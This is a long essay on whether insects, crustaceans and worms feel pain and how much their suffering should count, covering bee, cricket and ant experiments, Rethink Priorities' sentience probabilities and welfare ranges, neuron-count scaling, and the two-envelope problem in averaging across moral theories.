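Most of the behavioural evidence on insects once came from bees. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, researchers touched one antenna with a probe heated to 65°C. For the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other, and more than bees did after an unheated probe or no touch. A hot probe leaves no residue, so the grooming is harder to explain as cleaning.

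In May 2026 a team published a similar test on house crickets, which people farm in the hundreds of billions. The researchers describe it in Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*. Each of 80 crickets experienced the hot probe, the unheated probe and no contact, in random order, and observers scored the films without knowing which condition they showed. Heat more than doubled the chance that a cricket groomed the touched antenna and roughly quadrupled the time it spent grooming it. The grooming tapered off over several minutes. According to *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, neither the animal's sex nor a more stressful environment made any difference.

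The evidence from ants is more mixed. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, amputated or burned one foot of black garden ants and then put the ants on a plate that slowly heated up. Four days after the injury, ants with an amputated foot sped up at 36°C, while uninjured ants did so only at 38°C. That resembles allodynia, in which a harmless touch or mild warmth hurts after an injury. Burned ants did not speed up until 40°C, although they began spending more time moving at a lower temperature than uninjured ants did. There was limited evidence that injury made the ants react more intensely to harmful heat, and none by the fourth day.

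Caterpillars can also reduce such responses. *Caterpillars suppress nocifensive behaviours during the quiescent ‘sphinx’ state* (Kondakath, Messinger and colleagues, 2025) found that tobacco hornworms react less to harmful stimuli after a gentle disturbance makes them curl up, and that they need their brains to enter this state. But they also react less to harmless stimuli, so the effect is not specific to pain.

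These experiments make it harder to argue that insects act only on fixed reflexes. But they don't show whether insects feel pain or process damage in complex ways without feeling it, and Vorjans and colleagues say that such proxies never definitively prove pain.

### From markers to a percentage

Rethink Priorities needed actual probabilities in order to adjust its welfare ranges for the chance that an animal feels nothing. Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains the procedure:

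1. Combine estimates that three researchers made in 2019, giving each equal weight. The result is the prior, the credence held before looking at the markers.
2. Grade each marker for the species and turn the grade into a probability. "Likely yes" becomes 75–100%, for example, and "likely no" becomes 0–25%.
3. Simulate the species 10,000 times, with each marker present or absent according to its probability, and add up the markers each time.
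4. Compare the total with the total for markers that sometimes operate unconsciously in humans. Raise the prior if the species has more, and lower it if it has fewer.

The last step is a sensible attempt to discount behaviour that needs no feeling. But the formula raises the comparison to the power of ¼, an exponent Duffy calls "somewhat arbitrary". This turns a ratio of one half into about 0.84, so the markers often make little difference. Crabs stay at 43% and bees go from 45% to 47%, but black soldier flies fall from 46% to 29%. For many species, then, the final figure is close to what three people estimated in 2019. Waldhorn et al. report in *Estimating Invertebrate Sentience* that their team of four had split evenly over whether to publish such numbers.

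When the reviewers found no evidence either way about a marker, the simulation counted it as absent. Duffy acknowledges that this lowers the estimates for neglected animals. Birch and colleagues, by contrast, do not count a gap in the research against an animal. Giving "likely no" markers some chance of being present raises the estimates.

### Seven per cent for a worm

The procedure gives a mean probability of sentience of 8.2% for silkworms, which are moth caterpillars, and 6.8% for *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode about a millimetre long that biologists often study.

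The silkworm figure is based largely on earthworms, because nobody had estimated a probability for silkworms in 2019 and Duffy gave them the earthworms' prior. The final probability for earthworms is 8.3%. Shrimps did not go through the procedure and received the prior for crabs instead.

The nematode's prior of 7.8% depends heavily on how one phrase was converted into numbers. One of the three researchers had given verdicts in words, and "probably no" was converted to a range of 10–35%. The other two put the probability below 1% and below 2%. The midpoint of the first range is 22.5%, and a third of that is 7.5%, which is nearly all of the prior. If "probably no" had been converted to 1–5%, the prior would have been 2% at most.

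The median simulated probability of sentience for nematodes is 0.4%, but an expected value calculation uses the mean, which is 17 times higher because of one comparatively generous judgment.

Researchers who worked on the estimates have since said that they have little confidence in the probabilities of sentience, that the 6.8% estimate for nematodes should be lower, and that the method is unsuitable for organisms without complex brains. A critic asked why it should then apply to silkworms, whose estimate is 8.2%. They answered that adult insects were meant to be the borderline cases, and that the project included juveniles such as silkworms to see what the model implied. The critic is right that the difference between the two estimates is too small to justify treating the animals differently, but this is as much a reason to doubt the silkworm estimate as to trust the nematode one.

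The philosopher Kristin Andrews thinks the evidence on nematodes is better than people assume. *C. elegans* has nociceptors, combines information from different senses in its brain and learns by association, and morphine changes how quickly it reacts to heat. These findings meet four of the eight criteria, enough for "substantial evidence" under the 2021 scheme. Hungry worms will also cross a noxious barrier to reach food, though Birch and colleagues suspect that one reflex is merely inhibiting another. According to *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024), a summary of Birch's later book, Birch seems fairly confident that nematodes are driven by stimulus and response. So either nematode sentience deserves more credence than Birch gives it, or the criteria are too easy to meet.

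### Machines that show the markers

Dawkins (2022), in *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines*, argues that simple machines could easily meet all eight criteria. *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (2026) supports the general worry, reporting that it is easy to build signs of consciousness into a minimal artificial agent. It recommends against attributing consciousness to machines on behaviour alone, and says researchers should also inspect how the system works and test whether disabling the relevant mechanism removes the sign.

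*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) discusses a fairly simple agent that keeps returning to a place because misleading signals make it expect a state it prefers. Scientists treat similar place preferences in animals as evidence of feeling. The paper attributes feelings to the agent because of the mechanism behind its choices, not because it shows this preference.

Video-game characters also avoid threats and pursue rewards. In *Do video game characters matter morally?*, Brian Tomasik accepts the comparison with animals and argues that the characters differ mainly in the complexity of their thought and emotion. He concludes that if we care a lot about animals, we may have reason to care a tiny bit about the more elaborate characters. Most people would instead conclude that this behaviour is poor evidence of sentience.

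Our shared evolutionary history with other animals partly answers this objection. A programmer can make a character limp without giving it anything like a nervous system, but nobody designed a crab to look as if it were in pain. Crabs share nociceptors with us, and a common evolutionary origin makes it more plausible that similar behaviour has a similar cause. This reply works well for rats, but it is weaker for crabs and bees, and weaker still for a worm whose behaviour we can largely explain by simple circuits.

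### Theories that choose different markers

Which markers matter also depends on what consciousness is, and theories of it differ. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to information being available throughout the brain, while other theories emphasise the midbrain or feedback within sensory areas. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* points out that very simple systems can satisfy a permissive interpretation of such theories, while a strict interpretation may require every feature of the mechanism as it occurs in humans. *Only mammals and birds are sentient* describes the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's theory, on which an animal can perceive a stimulus and respond to it without any conscious sensation.

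If Humphrey is right, a cricket grooming its antenna does not show that it feels anything. Someone who is 70% confident in theories on which no insect is sentient can be at most 30% confident that crickets are sentient, however many of the eight criteria they meet, unless the experiments also change her confidence in those theories. Adding up markers hides this limit because it treats a disagreement about what consciousness requires as a lack of data about crickets.

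### Whether near-certainty is easier to defend

None of these objections shows that the probability is close to zero. Rethink Priorities says there is "no good argument" for a credence below 1% that adults of the invertebrate species it studied are sentient. For pigs, chickens, carp and salmon, it sets the minimum at 30%. Anyone who is 99.9% sure that a crab feels nothing must be at least 99.9% sure that every theory on which it does feel is false. That is a lot of confidence for a field in which some scientists once held that only animals with a neocortex could be sentient. That view lost favour after others found structures in birds that arguably serve the same function.

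The 1% minimum did not cover nematodes, and the same reasoning does not justify a minimum for them. Someone who cannot rule out that nematodes are sentient could assign a probability of 1% or of one in a million. If being unable to rule out sentience justified 1% for nematodes, it might also justify 1% for bacteria. One critic of the estimates puts the probability for nematodes below 0.01%, which is at least 680 times lower than 6.8%. No experiment now available would show which figure is closer to the truth.

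## How much a sentient animal's suffering counts

Even if we knew that shrimps in ice slurry feel pain, we would still need to know how bad that pain is before comparing it with a child's malaria. The best-known estimates of this weight, *w*, come from the Moral Weight Project, which Rethink Priorities ran from May 2021 to February 2023. Nick Laing notes in *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* that 80,000 Hours relied on these estimates when it listed factory farming among the world's most pressing problems.

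We have no direct measure of how intense a pain is, even in people. *The Welfare Range Table*, which describes the project's survey of animal traits, points out that we judge human pain by behaviour, bodily changes and what people tell us. Comparing species is harder still. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* calls this a problem of underdetermination, meaning that the same data support several conclusions. If a carp struggles harder than a salmon in a net, it may be suffering more, or carp may struggle more than salmon at the same level of suffering.

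### What the project assumes

The Moral Weight Project's four assumptions are utilitarianism, hedonism, symmetry between pleasures and pains, and equal weight for equal welfare. Utilitarianism matters least here because, according to Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, it is needed to compare charities but not to estimate welfare ranges.

Hedonism matters more, because it makes how well or badly a life can go depend on how intense feelings can be. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* contrasts it with an objective list theory, on which knowledge, friendship, autonomy and meaningful work also make a life go better. Many animals can feel pleasure but cannot have most of these other goods, so the gap between how well their lives and ours can go is probably wider on such a theory than on hedonism.

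The assumption of equal weight, which philosophers call unitarianism, is easiest to accept within our own species. If two people stub their toes and it hurts them equally, their pains matter equally. The project applies the same assumption to a person and a chicken, but leaves open whether a chicken can feel a pain as intense as the person's worst.

Rethink Priorities uses invented numbers to show how welfare ranges can affect a decision about hens. In its example, the human range runs from −50 to 50 and the chicken's from −5 to 5. Suppose a caged hen is on average halfway to her worst state, at −2.5, and a hen in a cage-free barn is a quarter of the way there, at −1.25. Moving a hen from a cage to a barn then gains 1.25 units for each year she spends in the barn. Moving forty hens for a year gains 50 units, which is the value of one extra year of healthy life for a person.

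The last steps depend on the chicken's range being symmetric. If it ran from −9 to 1, it would still be a tenth of ours, but the same move would gain 2.25 units. So to calculate how much good a reform does, we need to know the animal's welfare range, where the neutral point lies in it, and how far the animal is from that point.

Rethink Priorities also defines the best human state modestly, as the average welfare of an average person in full health, because health charities count healthy years of life. If the range is symmetric around neutral, the worst human state is only as far below neutral as an ordinary healthy day is above it, which is hard to believe of burns or torture. The project defines animals' best and worst states in the same way, so the ratios could still be roughly right, but only if the definition leaves out similar shares of each species' real range.

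### From ninety traits to a number

The project starts from theories of what feelings are for. They may indicate how good or bad something is for an animal, provide a common scale for comparing options, or help the animal learn. On each theory, animals with more complex perceptions, decisions or emotions might also have more intense feelings. The researchers therefore used traits that indicate this complexity as proxies for the welfare range.

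1. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of about 90 traits in 11 farmed species. The traits included anxiety-like behaviour, parental care and reversal learning, which is the ability to stop making a response that used to earn a reward and switch to another.
2. They graded and simulated each species' traits much as they did for the probability of sentience, again counting a trait as absent if they found no evidence either way.
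3. They compared the results with humans, whom they assumed to have all the traits.
4. They repeated this with several models, which gave the traits different weights or counted different ones, and combined the results.
5. They adjusted the results for how fast each species may experience time and for the probability that it is sentient.

Rethink Priorities gave equal weight to eight models and left out four others it had built. It left out one on which all species have equal welfare ranges, because critics could accuse it of biasing the results in favour of animals. It left out another, based on quantities rather than on whether a trait is present, because too much of the data was missing. A comment on *Yes shrimp matter* reports that shrimps scored 0.43 on that model. The other two were left out because they required assumptions that the project did not otherwise make.

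The adjustment for time relies on the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. Some animals still see flicker at rates where we see a steady light, and they may fit more experience into each second. Rethink Priorities put the chance that this measure roughly tracks the speed of experience at about 40%, so it discounted the adjustment. On some models, the discounted adjustment still pushes an animal's range above ours.

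The table gives the project's 2023 estimates for four animals as fractions of the human range.

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The chicken's median compares how intensely chickens and people can feel at a given moment. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because people also live much longer. In an example from Rethink Priorities, an animal has half our range of feeling and lives for 10 years, so a person who lives for 80 years has 16 times its capacity for welfare.

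These figures already allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing, so they correspond to *p* × *w* rather than to *w* alone. Multiplying them by a probability of sentience would count the same doubt twice.

The median can also be misleading for shrimps, because an expected value calculation needs the mean. In a nearly identical set of results from Duffy, the shrimp's median is 0.029 but its mean is 0.19, more than six times as high, because some simulations give shrimps very wide ranges. The pig's median and mean are almost the same, at 0.512 and 0.484.

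Bees have a higher median than salmon (0.056). Rethink Priorities also finds this implausible, but kept the result because it knew of no non-arbitrary way to correct it. The adjustment for sentience may partly explain the result. According to one reader of the technical document, salmon and carp started from the probability of sentience estimated for crabs, and salmon ended up at 45%, slightly below bees. Anyone confident that fish feel pain should raise the salmon figure accordingly.

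Rethink Priorities is more confident in some broad conclusions than in its specific estimates. Assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it is 65% confident that the welfare ranges of pigs, chickens, carp and salmon are within a factor of ten of humans'. It is 60% confident that the welfare ranges of the invertebrates it studied are within a factor of a hundred of those vertebrates'. Even if both claims are true, a shrimp's welfare range could be as little as a thousandth of a human's.

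### The three models in the 2024 book

In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer introduces *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), a volume he edited from the project's work, and says its basic method is unchanged. However, its estimates differ from the 2023 ones and come from a simpler combination of three models, which *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities’s Moral Weights Project* describes.

- The neurophysiological model, with 30% of the weight, combines an animal's number of neurons, the number in the brain structures that integrate sensory information, and how densely they are packed.
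- The equality model, with 10%, gives every species the same range.
- The simple additive model, with 60%, counts how many of 48 behavioural proxies a species has.

Suppose, for illustration, that a sentient shrimp scores 0.001 on the neurophysiological model, 1 on the equality model and 0.2 on the additive model. With these weights, its average is (0.3 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 1) + (0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.22. The equality model contributes nearly half of the total, although it has only a tenth of the weight. The neurophysiological model contributes almost nothing, and lowering its score to a billionth would still leave the average at about 0.22.

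No sentient animal can have an average range below 0.1 in the book's scheme, however simple its brain, because the equality model alone contributes that much. Giving the equality model 0.1% of the weight would lower this minimum to 0.001. The average range for the simplest animals therefore depends heavily on how seriously we take the idea that all sentient animals can feel equally intensely.

In a comment on Laing's essay, Vasco Grilo, who estimates the cost-effectiveness of helping animals, objects that the weights are close to arbitrary and that the book seems to spend only one line on them. He argues that people who don't know how to weigh several models rarely give any of them a tiny weight, so a bad model can have far too much influence. He imagines asking seven-year-olds which exponent describes how gravity weakens with distance. If 60% chose the correct answer of −2, 20% chose −20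 and 20% chose −200, the average would be −45.2. It would be sensible to ignore that average because the children would be guessing.

The comparison shows why we can't treat the output as a measurement, though it is a little unfair, since physicists know the right exponent and nobody knows a shrimp's range. Fischer agrees, calling the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He thinks they make sense if we also accept that hedonism leads us to expect fairly small differences between species, and that we should not posit a difference we cannot justify. The results depend heavily on the second idea, since someone who thought we should not posit a similarity we cannot justify could arrive at much lower numbers for the same animals.

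The averages in *Weighing Animal Welfare* are well above the 2023 medians for shrimps and black soldier flies, but closer to them for pigs and chickens. Part of the increase may come from comparing averages with medians. The book has no estimate for larvae, so the silkworm figure comes only from the earlier work. The book's own page describes its results as "tentative, proof-of-concept".

### Counting neurons

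A human has about 200 times as many neurons as a pig, but the median estimate of a pig's welfare range in 2023 was about half of ours. Laing thinks neuron counts should have had more weight, because we can measure them and they roughly match both intelligence and our intuitions about which animals matter most.

It isn't clear why more neurons should make a pain worse, though. *Reasons To Be Skeptical* points out that many neurons may handle tasks unrelated to feeling, such as arithmetic. Neurons also differ in size, firing rate and number of connections, so two animals with the same number of neurons could have very different ranges. David Mathers, who has a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness and briefly worked on the project, could not think of any philosopher or scientist who holds that more neurons make experiences more intense. He later warned readers not to rely too heavily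 on this, because he had not searched the literature properly.

The commenter on *Yes shrimp matter* takes the opposite view, arguing that when two networks of neurons connect, the combined network scores higher on measures of integrated information than the sum of the two separate scores. The commenter concludes that we should devote resources to animals at most in proportion to their number of neurons. This would matter for welfare ranges if integrating more information made feelings more intense, but a network could integrate more information without feeling anything more strongly.

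The dispute makes an enormous difference to small animals. *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?* supposes that an animal's welfare range is a power of its relative number of neurons:

welfare range = (animal's neurons ÷ human's neurons)<sup>*k*</sup>

If the exponent *k* is 0, every sentient animal has the same range as us, whatever its number of neurons. If *k* is 1, the range is proportional to the number of neurons. Above 1, the range falls faster than the number of neurons. Grilo considers anything from 0 to 2 reasonable. He estimates that a shrimp has a millionth as many neurons as we do and a chicken 0.00244 times as many, which gives these ranges.

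| Exponent *k* | Chicken | Shrimp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.188 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.000006 | 0.000000000001 |

A sentient shrimp's range is therefore equal to a human's at one end of the table and a trillionth of it at the other. The same change in the exponent reduces a chicken's range by a factor of only about 170,000. The number of neurons is also uncertain. The comment on *Yes shrimp matter* puts a shrimp's at 0.01% of a human's, a hundred times Grilo's figure.

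Grilo found that an exponent of 0.188 fits the book's estimates fairly well, but this does not show that neurons explain how intensely animals feel. The additive model counts abilities, many of them cognitive, and animals may need more neurons to have more abilities.

In a comment on *Discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point*, Grilo compares the good done per dollar by Shrimp Welfare Project's stunning programme with that done by the top charities of GiveWell, which mainly evaluates health programmes for people. The stunning programme does 1.68 million times as much good with an exponent of 0, 1.68 times as much with an exponent of 1, and 1.68 millionths as much with an exponent of 2. A donor who accepts every other step of the argument could therefore favour either the shrimp programme or GiveWell's charities, depending on the exponent, and no experiment now available would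 show which exponent is right. Narrowing the probability of sentience from between 10% and 90% to a single figure would change the result by a factor of nine at most.

### Whether the project's choices favoured animals

Laing identifies four points at which the project chose the option that led to higher numbers for animals, though he says that none of these choices was necessarily wrong. He runs a charity for people and describes himself as biased towards human welfare.

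- The researchers were either animal advocates or neutral, and he found none who had publicly doubted that animals have high moral weight. He puts no number on this.
- Assuming hedonism may have raised the estimates by a factor of 1.5 to 10.
- Giving little weight to neurons may have raised them by 1.5 to 5.
- Treating a behaviour in an animal as equal to the same behaviour in a human may have raised them by 2 to 10, though he says this range is a guess.

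Together these imply that the medians could be between about 5 and 500 times too high.

Fischer replies that showing the choices favour animals does not settle whether they were wrong. To doubt the main result, we would need reason to think that other researchers would find that chickens feel much less pain, that neurons are a good guide to intensity, or that there is a principled way to discount behaviour. He also lists choices that went against animals. The project gave no credit for senses that humans lack, such as detecting magnetic fields. It treated gaps in the evidence as missing traits, and it included brain measures that its own researchers thought exaggerated the differences.

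He seems right about neurons. The project averages its models, so giving neurons somewhat more weight hardly changes the result. Grilo calculates that neurons would need about 81% of the weight for the chicken's estimate to fall by a factor of five, the top of Laing's range.

The dispute about hedonism is harder to settle. Rethink Priorities suggests that an objective list theory might triple the difference between humans and animals, and allows for a factor of ten to be cautious. One reader who rejects hedonism replied that the difference could be greater for someone who values life, freedom and achievement highly and thinks that most animals can't have them. Fischer answered that many campaigns for farmed animals would look very good even if these goods made the human welfare range a hundred times wider than any animal's. That answer depends on how many animals a campaign can help and doesn't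 establish how wide their ranges are.

Laing's fourth juncture seems to identify a real weakness in the additive model. Pigs and people both show anxiety-like behaviour, and the model gives each the same credit for it, though a person's anxiety may be far more intense. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that many traits come in degrees, and says the results could change significantly if reversal learning had ten levels and shrimps reached only the second. Fischer worries that unprincipled discounts would let our biases take over. But giving full credit is also a choice, and the literature rarely contains the measurements needed to justify either a discount or full credit.

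Adding more proxies might not help. *Reasons To Be Skeptical* suggests that a list of 5,000 traits instead of 48 would probably favour animals with sophisticated minds, because they have a much larger number of narrow abilities. Fischer replies that there are errors in both directions, since better research on neglected species such as fish and flies would probably raise their scores.

Even very large corrections might not change what a donor should do. In response to an earlier version of Laing's multipliers, Grilo cut the project's ranges to about 0.26% of their original size. On his estimates, stunning shrimps still did 112 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities, and campaigns for chickens did 3.9 times as much. A donor who wants to use Laing's objections to put children first would therefore need a much larger correction for shrimps than for chickens, or a different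 objection.

### Whether telling more pains apart makes the worst pain worse

An objection from August 2026 about what the proxies measure relies on the difference between a being's welfare range and its acuity, which is the number of different levels of pain and pleasure it can tell apart. A man who could feel the slight discomfort of a warm room and the worst agony any human can feel, but nothing in between, would have very low acuity and a full human range. An animal could also have a thousand levels of pain, none worse than a pinprick.

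An animal can also evolve more levels of pain without its worst pain becoming more intense. Suppose an ant has only two levels, a mild one for ordinary hunger and the fear of drowning, and a stronger one for starvation. When it is slightly hungry and sees a leaf floating in a puddle, its hunger and fear are equally strong, so it may risk drowning for a meal it does not urgently need. Its descendants would do better with a third level. Evolution could add one between the other two and use it for the fear of drowning. Or it could add a more intense pain for starvation and use the old upper level for drowning. Both changes solve the ant's problem, but only the second makes its worst pain more intense.

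Complex decisions are therefore evidence that an animal needs more grades of pain, but not necessarily more intense pain. This undermines the project's inference from complex perceptions and choices to a wide range of intensity. Adam Shriver, one of the project's contributors, conceded in 2024 that evaluating things more finely does not obviously make experiences more intense.

There are some reasons to expect a connection. An animal in needless agony from hunger might neglect its thirst, and strong pain might require more energy. Neither reason is decisive. Avoiding starvation should sometimes take priority over everything else, and we do not know whether a pain that feels worse takes more energy to produce. A mild pain could also move an animal to act as reliably as a severe one if nothing competed with it.

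We would be inventing a number if we assumed that evolution added finer grades of pain half the time and stronger pains the other half. Even if that number were right, we still wouldn't know whether the range grows in proportion to acuity or much more slowly.

The objection removes one reason to think that shrimps feel less than we do, so it does not favour humans over shrimps. It also removes one reason to think that the project's numbers are roughly right, and it can undermine comparisons between animals. On one set of estimates, money spent on farmed insects does more good than money spent on chickens unless a chicken's range is at least about 8.5 times as wide as an insect's. If the proxies measure acuity, we can't use them to work out whether a chicken's range is that much wider.

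### Whether equal pains count equally

On the hierarchical view, a chicken's pain could count for less than a person's even if we somehow solved all these problems and found that the two pains were equally intense.

Rethink Priorities considers the view very hard to defend, but mostly cites critical reviews of the most systematic defence. The main objection is that the view is arbitrary. Its defenders have to name some feature that makes a person's pain count for more, such as the ability to plan a life. If a burn is worse for someone who can plan because she dreads the scars and the missed work, then she suffers more, and her welfare range already includes the difference. If the burn is no worse for her, her ability to plan seems irrelevant to how much it matters.

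Human beings also differ in abilities such as planning. A newborn baby cannot plan, so a hierarchy based on each individual's abilities would discount the baby's pain. A hierarchy based on the typical abilities of the species would avoid this, but it would make an individual's pain count for more because of what other members of its species can do.

A defender can reply that we don't care only about how things feel. Most people think that killing a person is a graver wrong than killing a chicken, even if both die painlessly, and they may see the higher status of persons as a moral fact that needs no further justification. Unitarianism also has to assume some moral claim without further justification. This reply is fairly convincing about killing, where a person's plans and relationships are plainly at stake, but less so about a burn that feels the same to a person and a chicken.

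Anyone who holds this view also has to decide how large the discount is. In Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's calculation, insects had an expected weight about a hundred times that of all living humans. A tenfold discount would leave insects well ahead, a hundredfold discount would make the two sides roughly equal, and a ten-thousandfold discount would put humans far ahead. The idea that people have a higher status doesn't determine which discount is right. Someone who picks the largest because it keeps humans first has assumed the answer that the weights were meant to help find.

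A person who is unsure whether to accept the hierarchical view can sensibly average it with unitarianism only if the two views measure value in the same unit.

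## Averaging over theories that use different units

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in unitarianism and 0.5 in a hierarchical view on which a chicken's pain counts one hundredth as much as an equal human pain. The obvious thing to do is to average the two weights, 1 and 0.01:

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.505

A chicken's pain then counts about half as much as a human's. But she could just as well have asked how many chickens a human is worth. The answer is 1 on unitarianism and 100 on the hierarchical view, so the average is:

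(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 100) = 50.5

If a human is worth 50.5 chickens, a chicken is worth 1/50.5 of a human, or about 0.02. The two answers differ by a factor of about 25, even though her credences haven't changed and the arithmetic is correct both times.

The choice of unit can reverse a decision. Suppose she can spare either ten chickens or one person from pain of the same intensity. With the human as the unit, the ten chickens are worth 5.05 people, so she should help the chickens. With the chicken as the unit, the person is worth 50.5 chickens, so she should help the person.

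This happens because averaging an uncertain ratio favours whichever being is not the unit. A ratio of 100 raises an average much more than a ratio of 1/100 lowers it. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (St. Jules, 2024) discusses a more extreme case from Holden Karnofsky, then head of the funder Open Philanthropy. Suppose a chicken is equally likely to count 1% as much as a human or not at all. With the human as the unit, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. With the chicken as the unit, there is an even chance that a person is worth infinitely many chickens, so the average is infinite and no number of chickens could outweigh one person.

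### The puzzle of the two envelopes

Probability theory has a similar puzzle. Someone puts money in one envelope and twice as much in another, then shuffles them. You pick one and may switch before opening it. If your envelope holds *x*, the other holds either 2*x* or *x*/2 with equal probability, so its expected value seems to be 1.25*x* and you should switch. But the same reasoning would then apply to the other envelope, so you should switch back.

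Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, shows that one version of this argument fails because the unit changes size. Suppose the envelopes hold $50 and $100. Switching gains you $50 if you have the $50 and loses you $50 if you have the $100, so on average it gains you nothing. The calculation went wrong because *x* was $50 when the other envelope held twice as much and $100 when it held half as much.

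According to Ackermans, ratios are safe to average if we can divide the possibilities into cases where the ratios are constant and the unit has the same expected size in each case. The total in the two envelopes meets this condition when used as the unit. Each envelope holds either a third or two thirds of that total, which averages to a half.

"One chicken" may also be a unit that changes size, but the chicken case differs from the puzzle in two ways. First, we know that switching envelopes is pointless because we have the same information about both. We have no such reason to think that chickens and people deserve equal treatment, so one of the two averages might be correct. Second, in the puzzle we can always count in dollars, which are worth the same whichever envelope we hold, but two moral theories may have no such common unit.

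### When the doubt is about facts

Brian Tomasik illustrates why this matters in *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering. Suppose we can spare either two elephants or one human from a temporary pain. Using an outdated estimate, Tomasik assumes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. If it is equally likely that an elephant counts as much as a human and that moral weight is proportional to neuron count, the two elephants are worth either 2 humans or half a human. The average is 1.25 humans, so we should help the elephants. But the human is worth either half as much as the two elephants or twice as much, which averages to 1.25 times their value, so we should help the human.

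Whether we can resolve this depends on what we are unsure about. Suppose we have settled that what matters is the amount of pleasure, measured by the activity of certain neurons. We know from studying human brains that one human's pleasure measures 1. We have studied elephants less, and think two of them would have either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability. The elephants' expected pleasure is then 1.25, which is higher than the human's 1. Calculating from the elephants' side cannot reverse this ranking, because both amounts are measured in the same unit of neural activity.

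The chicken example works the same way if the doubt is about what chickens feel. Suppose someone is certain that equal pains count equally, and let the pain of a human's broken leg be 100. She thinks a chicken's broken leg is equally likely to hurt just as much (100) or a hundredth as much (1). The chicken's expected pain is 50.5, so it is worth 0.505 of the human's. The human's pain is therefore worth 100 ÷ 50.5, or about two chickens' pains. The earlier figure of 50.5 chickens would be wrong here because it treats one chicken's pain as the same amount in both cases.

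Human pain is not always the right unit, even for a factual question. If we somehow knew that the chicken's pain was 1 and thought the human's was equally likely to be 1 or 100, the human's expected pain would be 50.5, and the chicken's would be worth about 0.02 of it. So we need to know which of the two pains we are unsure about, as well as how likely each ratio between them is.

### When the doubt is about morals

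Multiplying all of a moral theory's values by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks our options. Tomasik uses this to show a problem with averaging over theories. Suppose one theory gives a human a value of 1 and the two elephants 0.5, while a rival gives the human 1 and the elephants 2. If we consider the theories equally likely, the elephants have the higher average value, 1.25 to 1. Now multiply every value in the first theory by 1,000. Its ranking stays the same, but the human now has the higher average, 500.5 to 251.

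Tomasik concludes that we should not average a chicken's weight over moral views. Someone who gives equal credence to weights of 2/3 and 1/10 should not conclude that a chicken is worth 0.38 of a human, because that figure depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Tomasik would rather allocate his resources as if representatives of the two views had bargained over them in a parliament.

An example in *Moral Uncertainty* shows what the choice of scale could mean to someone who holds these views. Thomas believes that human welfare is ten times as valuable as animal welfare, because humans are rational as well as sentient. He then comes to believe that the two are equally valuable. He could have reached this same ratio in two ways. He might have decided that rationality adds nothing, so human welfare is worth less than he thought, or that animals are rational in the relevant sense, so animal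 welfare is worth more than he thought.

The table applies this to the person who is split between unitarianism and a hundredfold hierarchy.

| View | Human's pain | Chicken's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical view | 100 | 1 |
| Unitarianism that raises chickens | 100 | 100 |
| Unitarianism that lowers humans | 1 | 1 |

If her unitarianism raises the value of chickens to that of humans, the averages are 100 for the human and 50.5 for the chicken, which gives the ratio of 0.505. If it lowers the value of humans to that of chickens, the averages are 50.5 and 1, and the ratio is about 0.02. If she splits her credence in unitarianism equally between the two versions, the averages are 75.25 and 25.75, and a chicken is worth about 0.34 of a human.

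*Moral Uncertainty* recommends this sort of approach when there is no obvious way to compare two theories, and treats the scale as another uncertainty. That makes the calculation possible, but she needs a credence in each version of unitarianism. She may have an opinion about whether rationality adds value to a human's pain. It is harder to see what reason she could have for giving the two versions equal credence rather than odds of nine to one, and the result depends on those odds.

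### Two ways to find a common unit

One way to avoid choosing a scale is to give each theory the same distance between its worst and best outcomes. With the ten chickens and the person, the worst outcome is that all eleven suffer and the best is that none do. On unitarianism, helping the chickens takes us 10/11 of the way from worst to best, and helping the person takes us 1/11. The hierarchical view reverses these fractions, so the two options tie if we give the two views equal credence. With more than ten chickens, we should help the chickens, and with fewer, we should help the person. This method in effect values a chicken at a tenth of a human, which is a third answer from the same credences.

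This rule treats the theories equally, but Tomasik doubts that we should generally follow it. Someone unsure whether only her own welfare matters or every animal's does would probably have to be selfish, because it is much easier to improve one life by a given fraction than to improve all of them by that much. *Moral Uncertainty* objects that the rule changes values on which two theories agree. Suppose one utilitarian theory counts only humans, while another also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. In a world of 100 humans and 800 animals, the total value is 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. Scaling the second total down to 100 would reduce the humans' value on that theory from 100 to 20, although the theories disagree only about animals.

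The alternative is to look for something that both theories value for the same reasons. In an example from Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Clara is certain that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is too. The theories she is considering agree about the value of pleasure, so she can use it as the unit. Likewise, someone who is sure how much human suffering matters, and unsure only whether animal suffering matters too, can keep the value of human suffering fixed.

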